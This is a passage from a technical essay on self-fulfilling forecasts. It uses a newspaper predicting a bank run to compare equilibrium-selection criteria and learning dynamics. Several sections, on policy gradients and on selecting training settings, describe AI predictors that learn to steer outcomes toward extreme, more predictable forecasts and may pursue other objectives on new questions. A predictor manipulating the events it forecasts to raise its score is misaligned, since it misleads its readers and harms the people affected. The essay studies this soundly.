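a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

which generally changes if a and b trade places. With natural logarithms, the losses are as follows:

| Pair of forecasts | Loss from leaving the lower one | Loss from leaving the higher one | Risk-dominant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.751 | 0.6 |
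| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.226 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.758 | 1.758 | neither |

The announcer and the modeller have the same loss at each equilibrium, so each product is the square of the figure in the table. When 0.1 is compared with 0.6, the products are 0.303 for 0.1 and 0.564 for 0.6. When 0.6 is compared with 0.9, they are 0.097 for 0.6 and 0.051 for 0.9. The middle forecast therefore risk-dominates both others, although it has the lowest expected score. Small errors also tend to push a forecaster away from it, as a later section explains.

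The belief thresholds give the same ranking. An announcer choosing between 0.1 and 0.6 needs to be about 58% sure that the modeller has chosen 0.1 before announcing it, but only about 42% sure that the modeller has chosen 0.6 before announcing 0.6.

### The effect of the scoring rule's curvature

The middle forecast wins because of the shape of G, the honest score. The loss from announcing b when the truth is a depends on how sharply G curves between the two points. Curvature counts for more the farther it is from a, so the curvature near b matters most. For the logarithmic score, the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 11 at 0.1 and at 0.9 but only about 4 at 0.6. Wrongly announcing an extreme forecast therefore tends to lose more than wrongly announcing 0.6. Under the quadratic score, the curvature is the same everywhere, so every pair ties.

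A different rule can reverse the ranking. The exponential rule from the previous section, with K = 125, gives the highest expected score to the highest fixed point, 0.9. But its curvature grows steeply with p, so the loss from leaving 0.1 for 0.6 is about 60 times the loss from leaving 0.6 for 0.1. When 0.9 replaces 0.6 in this comparison, the ratio is about 100. Risk dominance therefore selects 0.1.

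Risk dominance is in one respect less sensitive to the scoring rule than payoff dominance is. A small bonus for every week without a run broke the tie between the expected scores at 0.1 and 0.9. In the oracle game, that bonus adds the same amount to the scores for a correct forecast and a deviation, so it doesn't change any of the losses from deviating. A designer can therefore change the risk-dominant forecast by altering the scoring rule's curvature, but not merely by adding rewards for particular outcomes.

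These calculations use only the positions of the fixed points, not the depositors' gains and losses or the rest of the response function. The table would be the same whether the public reacted strongly or hardly at all to small changes in the forecast around 0.1, provided that the fixed points stayed at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

The middle forecast, 0.6, also has a positive product of losses, unlike its counterpart in the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which each hunter hunts the stag with probability 3/4. A hunter who alone departs from that equilibrium loses nothing, so the product is zero. In the oracle game, a player who alone moves away from 0.6 loses something because the score penalizes the mismatch between p and q.

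Restricting the players to two forecasts also affects the result. If the announcer thinks the modeller is equally likely to choose 0.1 or 0.6, the best announcement under any strictly proper rule is the average, 0.35, which the two-by-two game leaves out. When the players may choose any probability, even slight doubt about the modeller can move the best announcement away from a fixed point. The smallest threshold is then t = 1 for all three equilibria, so p-dominance does not rank them.

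### A partner with no interests

One could object that the modeller is only a mathematical device. The hunters would be hungry whether or not anyone described their hunt as a game, but the modeller has no stake beyond its assigned payoff function, which is largely arbitrary. Treutlein and Hudson originally gave the modeller a penalty of half the squared error, (f(p) − q)²/2, and noted that any function would work if the modeller did best at q = f(p).

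With their version and a logarithmic score for the announcer, 0.6 is still risk-dominant. The modeller's loss is the same on both sides of each comparison, so the announcer's loss determines the result. If the modeller's penalty becomes ten times as large whenever the announcement is below 0.5, the modeller still does best by choosing f(p), and the equilibria are still the three fixed points. But the modeller's loss from deviating at 0.1 is now ten times as large, and 0.1 risk-dominates the other two. Applying the larger penalty to announcements above 0.7 instead would make 0.9 risk-dominant. Whoever sets the modeller's penalty can therefore choose which equilibrium is risk-dominant without changing the newspaper's score or the depositors' behaviour.

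The objection would be weaker for an AI system that really had two parts, trained separately on the two payoffs. The losses would be facts about the system, and risk dominance might help predict which forecast it would settle on. But Treutlein and Hudson say that the two parts might collapse into one. Even if they stayed separate, that prediction would depend on how developers had trained the system, and it would not give the newspaper a reason to want that forecast.

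### Payoffs that belong to the readers

The depositors do have interests, and risk dominance applies to them as it does to the hunters. Suppose a bank has two large depositors with the payoffs of the stag hunt, where leaving the money in corresponds to hunting the stag. Withdrawing is then risk-dominant by 9 to 1. If an early-withdrawal charge cut the payoff from withdrawing from 3 to 1, leaving the money in would be risk-dominant by the same margin.

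If depositors behave as risk dominance predicts, such figures help forecast what they will do when nobody publishes anything. They could support a private prediction of a run, but they don't determine which forecast the newspaper should print. Risk dominance describes people who are unsure what the others will do, and a public forecast can change that uncertainty. The response function already includes the depositors' reaction to the forecast, including any fear of loss behind it. If f(0.1) = 0.1, a published forecast of 0.1 is accurate even if withdrawing is the safer choice for each depositor.

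The readers' payoffs help determine f, and so which forecasts would come true, while the predictor's payoffs determine what it gains by announcing one of them. A predictor that cares only about accuracy gains nothing by choosing the forecast that matches its readers' risk-dominant equilibrium. It would need another aim to have a reason to choose that forecast, such as sparing depositors from losses, and that aim might well favour a different one.

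The product of deviation losses therefore does not carry over to a lone predictor. The second factor is either missing, taken from an artificial partner, or based on the payoffs of people whose interests the predictor does not share. The belief threshold is more promising because it measures how sure a player has to be, which also makes sense for a single predictor. The predictor may be unsure, for instance, whether its readers will follow the forecast.

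Oesterheld and colleagues define f so that it already averages over anything the forecaster is unsure about, so such a doubt changes the response function itself. Suppose that depositors respond as before with probability λ, but otherwise ignore the newspaper and run with probability 0.9, perhaps because a rival paper has already printed that figure. The chance of a run after an announcement p becomes λf(p) + 0.9(1 − λ), and the gap between this chance and p is

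(0.9 − p) × [1.5λ(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6) + 1 − λ]

A forecast of 0.9 is always accurate, because the first factor is then zero. Any other accurate forecast must make the bracket zero. Since (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6) never falls below −0.0625, the bracket can be zero only if λ is at least about 0.914. A reassuring forecast can therefore be accurate only if the newspaper is more than 91% sure that readers will follow it.

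Now suppose that depositors who ignore the newspaper run with probability 0.1 instead. By the same calculation, an alarming forecast can be accurate only if λ is at least about 0.967, so a 5% chance that readers ignore the newspaper leaves 0.1 as the only accurate forecast. Against a background of alarm, the same 5% chance still allows an accurate low forecast, but raises it from 0.1 to about 0.18.

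By this measure, the low forecast tolerates more doubt than the high one. The comparison uses neither the newspaper's score nor the depositors' payoffs, but it assumes that readers who ignore the newspaper act as if they had heard the opposite forecast. The ranking is therefore useful mainly to a newspaper that does not know what such readers would do, since one that knew could work out the new fixed points.

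## Robustness to small errors and small doubts

One test of a forecast's robustness is whether it stays accurate when some readers ignore it. Game theorists have several tests of this kind, in which they disturb a game slightly and discard any equilibrium that has no close counterpart in the disturbed version. The disturbance can be occasional mistakes by the players, a small change in the payoffs, or slight uncertainty among the players about what the payoffs are.

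### Occasional mistakes

Selten had earlier defined a "perfect" equilibrium to exclude unreasonable plans for parts of a game that the players never reach. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he wrote that this definition left some of the difficulties in place. His new definition assumes that players occasionally choose some other strategy by mistake, as if their hands trembled. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if there is at least one pattern of ever rarer mistakes against which each player's strategy remains a best choice.

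Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three options for each player, of which two are enough here:

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **First chooses B** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. But a player who switches alone from B to A still gets 2, so B is as good as A only if the player is certain the other will choose B. If the other player has a 1% chance of choosing A by mistake, A is worth 1.99 on average and B only 1.98. A remains better however rare the mistakes are, though by a smaller margin, so the equilibrium at B fails the test even though it pays both players twice as much. The equilibrium at A passes because a player who switches alone from A to B loses 1, and a rare mistake by the other player cannot outweigh that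 loss.

An equilibrium is strict if every player would do worse by changing strategy alone. In a finite game, the smallest loss from such a change is positive, so sufficiently rare mistakes cannot outweigh it. Every strict equilibrium of a finite game is therefore trembling-hand perfect.

In the oracle game, the two-player version of the forecasting problem, every fixed point is a strict equilibrium because a strictly proper score penalizes any player who deviates alone. Tests that remove weakly supported equilibria, such as the one at B, therefore eliminate none of these fixed points.

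However, the theorem about strict equilibria is for finite games, and a newspaper can announce any number from 0 to 1. Under the quadratic score, moving from 0.1 to 0.1001 lowers a player's score by only 0.00000002, and smaller moves lower it even less. Because there is no smallest loss, even very rare mistakes will shift the best announcement slightly. Robustness therefore depends on whether the disturbed game still has an equilibrium close to the old one.

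All three bank-run forecasts survive rare mistakes. Suppose the announcer and the modeller each have a 1% chance of choosing a number at random between 0 and 1. The announcer then does best by naming the average of the modeller's possible choices, and the modeller by naming the average chance of a run. Solving these two conditions with the bank-run function gives equilibria in which the announcer intends to say about 0.113, 0.611 or 0.876. As mistakes become rarer, these numbers approach 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecasts survive because of the way f crosses the diagonal at each of them, since strictness alone would not have been enough.

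### Small changes in how readers react

M. K. Fort's *Essential and Non Essential Fixed Points* (1950) introduced a mathematical test that applies directly to those crossings and needs neither a second player nor payoffs. A fixed point is essential if every continuous function sufficiently close to f has a fixed point near it. If the newspaper's forecast is essential, it needs only a small correction when depositors react slightly differently from what the newspaper expected.

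The test is easy to apply when there are two outcomes. The bank-run function is above the diagonal just to the left of 0.1 and below it just to the right. If f changes by a small enough amount and stays continuous, both facts still hold, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere in between. The same argument works at 0.9, and at 0.6 with the directions reversed, so all three forecasts are essential.

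The low forecast tolerates larger changes than the high one. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the curve falls at most 5.4 percentage points below the diagonal, and between 0.6 and 0.9 it rises at most 2.2 points above it. If depositors were 2.5 points less likely to run after every possible announcement, the middle and high forecasts would both disappear, leaving only a forecast of about 6%. By contrast, any change smaller than 5.4 points leaves an accurate forecast somewhere between 0 and 0.3.

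A newspaper could use these margins to rank the forecasts, and the low one would rank first. But Fort's definition covers only arbitrarily small changes, so any positive margin satisfies it. Ranking by margin is a separate criterion, and it would require a view of which changes in depositors' behaviour are likely. If the newspaper thought depositors might be much more nervous than it had estimated, but not calmer, the high forecast would be the safest of the three.

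To see a forecast fail, consider a different public:

f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)²(0.9 − p)

The fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9. The curve crosses the diagonal at 0.9 but only touches it at 0.1, because the squared factor keeps the curve above the diagonal on both sides of 0.1. A newspaper that announces 10% is exactly right. But if a run becomes a tenth of a percentage point more likely after every announcement, the curve no longer reaches the diagonal near 0.1, and the only accurate forecast is just above 90%. If a run instead becomes a tenth of a point less likely, there are two accurate low forecasts, at about 6.5% and 13.6%. The forecast of 10% is therefore not essential, and a newspaper that had estimated f from data would have no good reason to rely on it.

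This fragile forecast is still a strict equilibrium of the oracle game. It even passes a version of Selten's test, which requires a forecast to survive only one pattern of mistakes. The disturbed game has equilibria near 0.1 if both players' mistakes always consist of saying 0, but not if they consist of choosing a number at random. Fort's test is stricter because the forecast must survive every small change.

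Some response functions have no essential fixed point. McLennan (1988), in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, gives the example of a function that equals 1/3 up to p = 1/3, follows the diagonal up to p = 2/3, and equals 2/3 after that. Every forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 is accurate, but tilting the middle of the curve slightly about any one of them makes all the others inaccurate. Only the interval as a whole is essential, meaning that every nearby function has a fixed point in it or close to it. Kinoshita and O'Neill extended the definition to such sets in the early 1950s. If a newspaper's readers responded this way, the test would support announcing a forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 but would not select a particular one.

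Wu and Jiang introduced the corresponding idea for finite games in 1962, according to a review of *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000). An equilibrium is essential if every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium near the original one. They proved that in generic finite games, meaning all but exceptional ones, every equilibrium is essential. *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs* (2018) reports that later authors extended the result to games with infinitely many actions.

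Forecasts are similar. A smooth curve that touches the diagonal without crossing it is exceptional, because almost any small change makes it either cross or miss, so the test rarely removes any forecasts. If f has a finite number of fixed points, at least one always remains, because a continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it must meet it robustly at least once. When the curve crosses the diagonal at several forecasts, as in the bank-run case, the test keeps them all.

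### Small doubts about the payoffs

One robustness argument does reduce several equilibria to one. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games with two players and two strategies each, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. It proves that as the errors shrink toward zero, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

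*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the result with two people deciding whether to invest. The example also fits two depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank. Withdrawing pays 0. Leaving the money in pays θ if the other depositor does the same and θ − 1 if the other withdraws, where θ measures the bank's health.

If both depositors knew θ exactly, each would do better to stay when θ was above 1 and to withdraw when θ was below 0, whatever the other did. Between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, one in which both stay and one in which both withdraw.

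Now suppose that each depositor sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus an independent random error, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before seeing the signals, both regard every value of θ as equally likely. The argument then proceeds in steps:

1. A depositor whose signal is below 0 expects θ to be below 0 and withdraws, whatever the other does.
2. A depositor whose signal is just above 0 thinks it almost as likely as not that the other's signal is below 0. Staying would then mean a probability of about one half of staying alone, which is not worth the risk. This reasoning rules out staying for any signal below about 0.15.
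3. Both depositors can work this out. One whose signal is slightly above 0.15 must therefore allow for the other's signal being below 0.15, which rules out staying up to about 0.25. The next round raises the limit to about 0.31, and further rounds bring it as close to 0.5 as desired.
4. The same argument works downwards from 1, where staying is better whatever the other does, and it rules out withdrawing for any signal above 0.5.

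Each depositor therefore stays if the signal is above 0.5 and withdraws if it is below. This cutoff is the same for errors of any size. If θ were known, a depositor would lose θ by leaving the equilibrium where both stay and 1 − θ by leaving the one where both withdraw, so staying would be risk-dominant exactly when θ was above 0.5. Morris and Shin stress that a tiny doubt can have a large effect. Even a depositor who is nearly certain that θ is 0.4 is influenced by the possibility that the bank is in a state where withdrawing is the only sensible choice.

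The argument also gives an answer when there are many depositors, a case where the belief thresholds of the previous section were of little use. Each depositor then behaves as if the share of the others who will stay were equally likely to be anything from none to all.

### A forecaster with nobody to second-guess

Every step after the first depends on one depositor's guess about the other's signal. The newspaper is not trying to match anyone with a separate signal about its scoring rule or its readers. Any doubt it has about how readers will react is already averaged into f, which may still cross the diagonal three times.

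If the announcer and the modeller in the oracle game receive separate noisy signals, the reasoning that selects an equilibrium has to start from a case in which one player has a choice that is best whatever the other does. The announcer never has such a choice, because it always does best by matching the modeller. The modeller has one only if readers might ignore the newspaper, which would make f flat. Even if the reasoning could start from that case, it would select an equilibrium in a game whose second player has largely arbitrary payoffs.

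The depositors, however, have to guess what the others will do, and global games describe them well. If they have only private signals, a forecaster who publishes nothing can work out a single outcome for each state of the bank. Publishing a forecast changes the situation because every depositor sees the same figure and knows that the others have seen it too.

Morris and Shin calculated how much such common information the result can tolerate. In their model, a published figure y tells everyone that θ is normally distributed around y with standard deviation τ, while each depositor's private signal has an error with standard deviation σ. Define

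γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

If γ is at most 2π, there is only one equilibrium whatever the published figure is. If γ is larger, some published figures lead to several. To guarantee a single equilibrium, the standard deviation of private errors can be at most about 0.13 when τ = 0.2, and about 0.034 when τ = 0.1. Making the public figure twice as precise thus requires private signals almost four times as precise to keep that guarantee.

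*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) gives a simpler condition for a model in which a bank suspends payments once enough depositors withdraw. Equilibrium is unique if and only if the private error is at most √(2π), or about 2.5, times the square of the public error. The reason is similar in both models. Depositors who rely mainly on their own signals find it hard to predict one another, whereas a precise public figure lets them coordinate on either staying or withdrawing.

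These conditions treat the quality of the public figure as given. Angeletos and Werning argue that it usually depends on what people privately know. A market price reflects the trades of people with private information, so it becomes more informative when their information improves. In their main model, the price becomes precise quickly enough that several equilibria exist whenever private errors are small. They obtain similar results when people see a noisy measure of how many others are withdrawing, much like a newspaper forecast based on queues outside the bank.

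Hellwig (2000), in *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, found that several equilibria can survive as all errors vanish if there is some valuable public information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the effect of prices among the recent criticisms of the global games approach. They also acknowledge that its arguments for a unique equilibrium depend on how precise public signals are relative to private ones.

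A newspaper could still publish a figure vague enough to keep γ below 2π, so that each announcement leads to a single equilibrium among the depositors. This uniqueness makes f a function, since f(p) is a single number only if the depositors' behaviour after the announcement p is determinate, but it does not limit how many fixed points f has.

Public information can also cause the overreaction that several fixed points require, even when the depositors' equilibrium is unique. With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, γ is about 3.5, well below the limit of 2π. Suppose the published figure worsens by 0.01 from 0.5. If the figure mattered only as information about the bank, an undecided depositor would need a private signal 0.0025 better to remain undecided. Because the other depositors have also read the figure, the private signal has to be about 0.039 better, more than fifteen times as much. Morris and Shin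 call this ratio the publicity multiplier, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 2π.

Angeletos and Werning describe a market with much the same problem as the newspaper. In one version of their model, an asset's payout depends on whether the crisis happens, so its price forecasts the crisis. But speculators also look at the price when deciding whether to attack, so the price influences the event it forecasts. Several prices can then clear the market in the same state of the economy, even though traders have slightly different private information.

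## Learning dynamics and long-run noise

A newspaper's first forecast is unlikely to be one of the three fixed points, so the newspaper will probably find that its forecasts miss and adjust them. Where it ends up depends on how it adjusts, and it may never reach some of the fixed points. Economists and machine learning researchers have both used this idea to narrow down a set of equilibria. It needs no second player, so it suits a lone predictor better than risk dominance does.

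### Repeated retraining

The simplest adjustment is to announce each week the probability that last week's announcement produced:

p_(t+1) = f(p_t)

Machine learning researchers call this repeated retraining, because the developer trains each new model on data the previous one generated. Every strictly proper score gives the same sequence, since f(p_t) is the best forecast of last week's conditions under all of them. Suppose for now that the newspaper can observe f(p_t) exactly.

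If the predictor starts at 0.5, its next forecasts are 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and after eleven weeks it is within a percentage point of 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, its next forecasts are 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and it approaches 0.9.

The slope of f explains why neither sequence goes to 0.6. If a forecast misses a fixed point by a small amount d, the next one misses it by about d times the slope there. The slope of the bank-run function is

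f′(p) = 1 − 1.5 [(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)]

and at each fixed point only one of the three products differs from zero:

| Fixed point | Remaining product | Slope of f | Effect of one week on a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | shrinks by 60% |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | 1.225 | grows by 22.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.64 | shrinks by 36% |

A newspaper that announces exactly 0.6 will keep announcing it, but any error grows. Starting from 0.599, the forecast takes about 22 weeks to fall to 0.5, so a few months of records could make 0.6 look stable.

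The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting forecasts that lead to it. Here the basin of 0.1 is everything below 0.6, and the basin of 0.9 is everything above 0.6. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the curve lies below the diagonal, so each forecast is lower than the last. Because f is increasing there, the forecast cannot jump past 0.1. Similarly, between 0.6 and 0.9, where the curve lies above the diagonal, forecasts rise toward 0.9 without passing it.

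### Training that takes outcomes as given

Developers usually train AI systems in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest, called the gradient. When a forecast affects the outcome, the gradient depends on whether the developer counts that effect. A stop-gradient instruction leaves out that effect by treating the probability of a run as fixed, even though the forecast influences it.

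With g again the slope of the honest score G, and g′ its curvature, the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

If p changes while q stays fixed, the score changes at the rate g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p), which is g′(p)(q − p). Putting in q = f(p) gives the update that Treutlein and Hudson derive:

p_(t+1) = p_t + α g′(p_t)(f(p_t) − p_t)

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Ordinary training on past outcomes works this way on average. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a model makes a forecast, observes whether there was a run, and adjusts to raise the score of that forecast on that outcome, its expected adjustment is the one above. The outcome is already a recorded fact when the developer computes the gradient, so the forecast's influence on it drops out.

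For the quadratic score, g′ is 4 everywhere, so a learning rate of 1/4 reproduces full retraining and a smaller rate moves the forecast part of the way to its retrained value.

The scoring rule affects the speed of training but not its direction. A strictly convex G has positive curvature, except perhaps at isolated points where training could stall, so the forecast rises when f(p) is above p and falls when f(p) is below p. If the steps are too small to jump over a fixed point, a forecast that starts between 0.1 and 0.6 falls toward 0.1, and one that starts between 0.6 and 0.9 rises toward 0.9. Every smooth strictly proper rule with positive curvature therefore gives the same basins. For example, a newspaper that starts at 0.5 moves to the low forecast even if the rule gives a much higher score at 0.9 than at 0.1.

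The steps have to be small to keep the forecast in its starting basin. The curvature of the logarithmic score is about 101 at p = 0.01. If a newspaper's forecast starts there, a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to about 0.73 in one step, into the other basin. A learning rate of 0.01 moves it to about 0.08, so it stays in the low basin.

With three or more outcomes, the curvature is a matrix. Oesterheld and colleagues' formula multiplies the gap by this matrix, which can turn the step's direction by up to a right angle. Different rules can then take different paths from the same start, and the argument for identical basins no longer holds.

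Small steps also help when a forecast is self-defeating. Suppose each extra percentage point in a traffic forecast lowers the chance of a jam by two points around a fixed point of 0.5. Retraining from 0.51 gives 0.48, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.66, doubling the distance from 0.5 each time. Small gradient steps from 0.51 move the forecast straight back to 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson's conditions for convergence from nearby starts are a slope between −1 and 1 for retraining, and a slope below 1 for gradient training with small enough steps.

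Economists have used the second condition since the 1980s to choose among equilibria in which people's expectations turn out to be correct. Evans and Honkapohja's *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001) is the standard account. It uses a function that maps each forecasting rule people might use to the economy's resulting behaviour. An equilibrium is expectationally stable if forecasts that move gradually towards the actual behaviour return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. When people forecast a single number, this again requires a slope below 1. The calculation is the same for the newspaper, although the learners in these models are the households and firms whose decisions make up the economy, whereas the newspaper learns about depositors who may not be learning at all. The same ambiguity also remains, because a curve that crosses the diagonal three times must cross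 it downwards at least twice, so at least two fixed points normally meet the condition.

### Training that counts its own influence

A policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, estimates how the expected score changes when the forecast and its consequences change together. The gradient of S(p, f(p)) is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p) f′(p)

The first term is the stop-gradient update, and the second is the reward for making the outcome more predictable. At the fixed point of 0.9, under the quadratic score, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so training pushes the forecast up to the performative optimum at 1.

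Training that follows this gradient in small steps also has two basins, but their boundary is at about 0.516 instead of 0.6. A newspaper that starts at 0.55 would arrive at 0.1 with a stop-gradient and be accurate, but with a policy gradient it would end up announcing a certain run. If it starts below 0.516, the policy gradient leads it to a forecast of about 0.03, which is only a local optimum. If it instead tried forecasts at random and learned the average score of each, it would end up announcing a certain run from any start.

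A stop-gradient in the training code does not determine which kind of predictor the developer gets. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a developer who tries many training settings and keeps those with the highest total score would favour settings that produce predictors that exploit the forecast's influence, even if each training run ignores that influence. They also warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained only on historical data might never learn to steer outcomes, because its predictions cannot change the past. If such a model later makes public forecasts and understands their effect, it might look for a fixed point without preferring any particular one.

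### When a stable forecast is hard to find

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved the first convergence theorem for retraining in this framework in 2020. It covers models with many parameters and combines three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. If

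ρ = εβ/γ

is below 1, every round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ, and the model converges to it from any start. As Kehrenberg and colleagues stress in their survey, the theorem guarantees nothing if any of its assumptions fails.

In the bank-run case with squared error, β/γ is 1 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so ρ is about 1.25. Retraining still converges from every start except 0.6, although the theorem does not guarantee this. No weaker version of the theorem would help choose a fixed point, because any condition that guarantees convergence to the same point from every start also guarantees that there is only one fixed point.

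In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the difficulty above ρ = 1 comes from retraining or from the problem itself. They proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the permitted error. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class.

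They take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose that the public responds to a forecast x with (1 − λ)x + λT(x). If λ is small, the response nearly equals the forecast, so ρ is barely above 1. But the response equals x if and only if T(x) = x, so anyone who could find the stable forecast precisely enough could also find a fixed point of T. They also proved that, for any method that learns only by deploying models and retraining, the number of rounds needed may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Fast methods exist when ρ is in a narrow band just above 1, including one that Diakonikolas published in 2025.

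A developer could bring ρ below 1 by adding a regularization term, a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that a regularized scoring rule is no longer proper, so it rewards misreporting even when the forecast has no influence.

This difficulty does not arise for a single probability. The newspaper can announce 0.5, find that the actual probability is lower, and conclude that a fixed point lies between 0 and 0.5. Halving the interval ten times locates it to within a tenth of a percentage point. This method finds 0.1 only because its first trial was below 0.6. If the first trial had been 0.65, the actual probability would have been higher than announced, and the search would have ended at 0.9.

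Too much influence can also stop learning from settling. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied predictors who update by a multiplicative form of gradient descent and whose predictions push the outcome the opposite way. With small enough learning rates, the predictors converge to the stable point. But for any fixed learning rate, strong enough total influence can make the process chaotic, even with a single predictor. Two sequences of predictions then repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again.

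When several newspapers forecast the same events, convergence also depends on who influences whom. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) show in *The Reflexivity Threshold* that retraining converges if the spectral radius of the matrix of these influences is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied in each round. Suppose four forecasters are arranged in a circle and each affects only the next, with strength 0.6. An earlier condition uses the square root of the sum of the squared influences, which is 1.2 here, too high to guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is 0.6, so the forecasters do converge.

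### Stable mixtures of forecasts

Some response functions have no fixed point because they jump. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so the actual chance jumps at the cutoff. In their simpler example, an event happens exactly when its forecast is at most 1/2, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

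Their solution is to let the forecaster randomize. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture generates. They prove that if a learning algorithm's average regret, measured against the best single model in hindsight, goes to zero, then choosing at random among all the models it has produced gives an approximately stable mixture. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of deployments needed to find such a mixture. That number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and only with the logarithm of the required precision.

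For a newspaper, however, a stable mixture is a much weaker guarantee than a fixed point. Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each week to decide whether to announce a 0% or a 100% chance of a run. Runs then follow 8.1% of the 0% forecasts and 94.6% of the 100% forecasts, so the average squared error is 0.0675. Repeating any single forecast every week would give an error of at least 0.2498 on the same outcomes, because runs happen in about half of all weeks. The mixture therefore passes the test although neither forecast is accurate. Under the stricter definition of regret that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the newspaper's average regret would stay above zero.

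The definition also does not determine which fixed point is reached. Announcing 0.1 every week satisfies it, as does announcing 0.9 every week or mixing the two forecasts in any proportion. A particular algorithm may still lead to one of them. One method Farina and Perdomo analyse is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest, which for the newspaper means announcing the share of past weeks that had a run. In the bank-run case, that share converges with probability one to either 0.1 or 0.9, and both outcomes are possible. An early run raises the next forecast, which makes another run more likely, so a few chance events at the beginning can determine which forecast the newspaper settles on.

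### Rare errors in the stag hunt

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions*, by Young, both published in 1993, proposed a way to choose between equilibria that are each stable under learning. They add rare random errors to the learning process. Occasionally enough errors coincide to move the players from one equilibrium to another, and over a long period the players spend most of their time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend in it stays above zero as the error rate approaches zero, and often only one equilibrium meets this condition.

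Suppose 100 hunters meet at random, and each makes the best choice given what the population did last round, except for a small probability ε of doing the opposite. Hunting the stag is better only if more than 3/4 of the others hunt it, so it takes about 25 simultaneous errors to move the population from stag to hares and about 75 to move it back. The probabilities are of the order of ε^25 and ε^75, so if ε is 1%, a population hunting the stag is about 10^100 times as likely to switch in a given round as one hunting hares.

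The number of errors required is each hunter's belief threshold multiplied by the population size. In two-player games with two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore harder to leave. Young reached the same result for such games with players who respond to a random sample of recent play instead of to the whole population. He also showed that the selected equilibrium may not be the risk-dominant one when players have more than two strategies.

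### The barriers between forecasts

The same idea applies to a single newspaper, since it requires only a learning process and some noise. The following calculation is new. Suppose that each week the newspaper moves its forecast a small fraction of the way toward the resulting probability, and that the new forecast is then shifted by a random error whose standard deviation is the same at every forecast.

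To escape from 0.9, the errors have to push the forecast down to 0.6 while training pushes it back up. The strength of that resistance at each point is the gap |f(p) − p|, and adding it up along the way gives the area between the curve and the diagonal:

from 0.1 up to 0.6: 1.5 ∫ (p − 0.1)(0.6 − p)(0.9 − p) dp = 0.0172

from 0.9 down to 0.6: 1.5 ∫ (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(0.9 − p) dp = 0.0044

We call these areas barriers. When the noise is small, the chance of an escape in a given period is roughly proportional to exp(−2 × barrier/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the weekly error divided by the fraction of the gap that the newspaper closes each week. The barrier around 0.1 is almost four times as large as the one around the high forecast, so the ratio of the two escape rates grows without limit as σ shrinks. Therefore only the low forecast is stochastically stable. If the newspaper closes a tenth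 of the gap each week and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, its forecast spends roughly 20,000 times as long below 0.6 as above it.

The low forecast also survived larger changes in how depositors react, so the two measures agree. But the result conflicts with risk dominance, which did not favour 0.1 in the oracle game under either the quadratic or the logarithmic score. The link between the two criteria holds for games with two strategies per player, but the newspaper can announce any number from 0 to 1.

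### Noise that varies with the forecast

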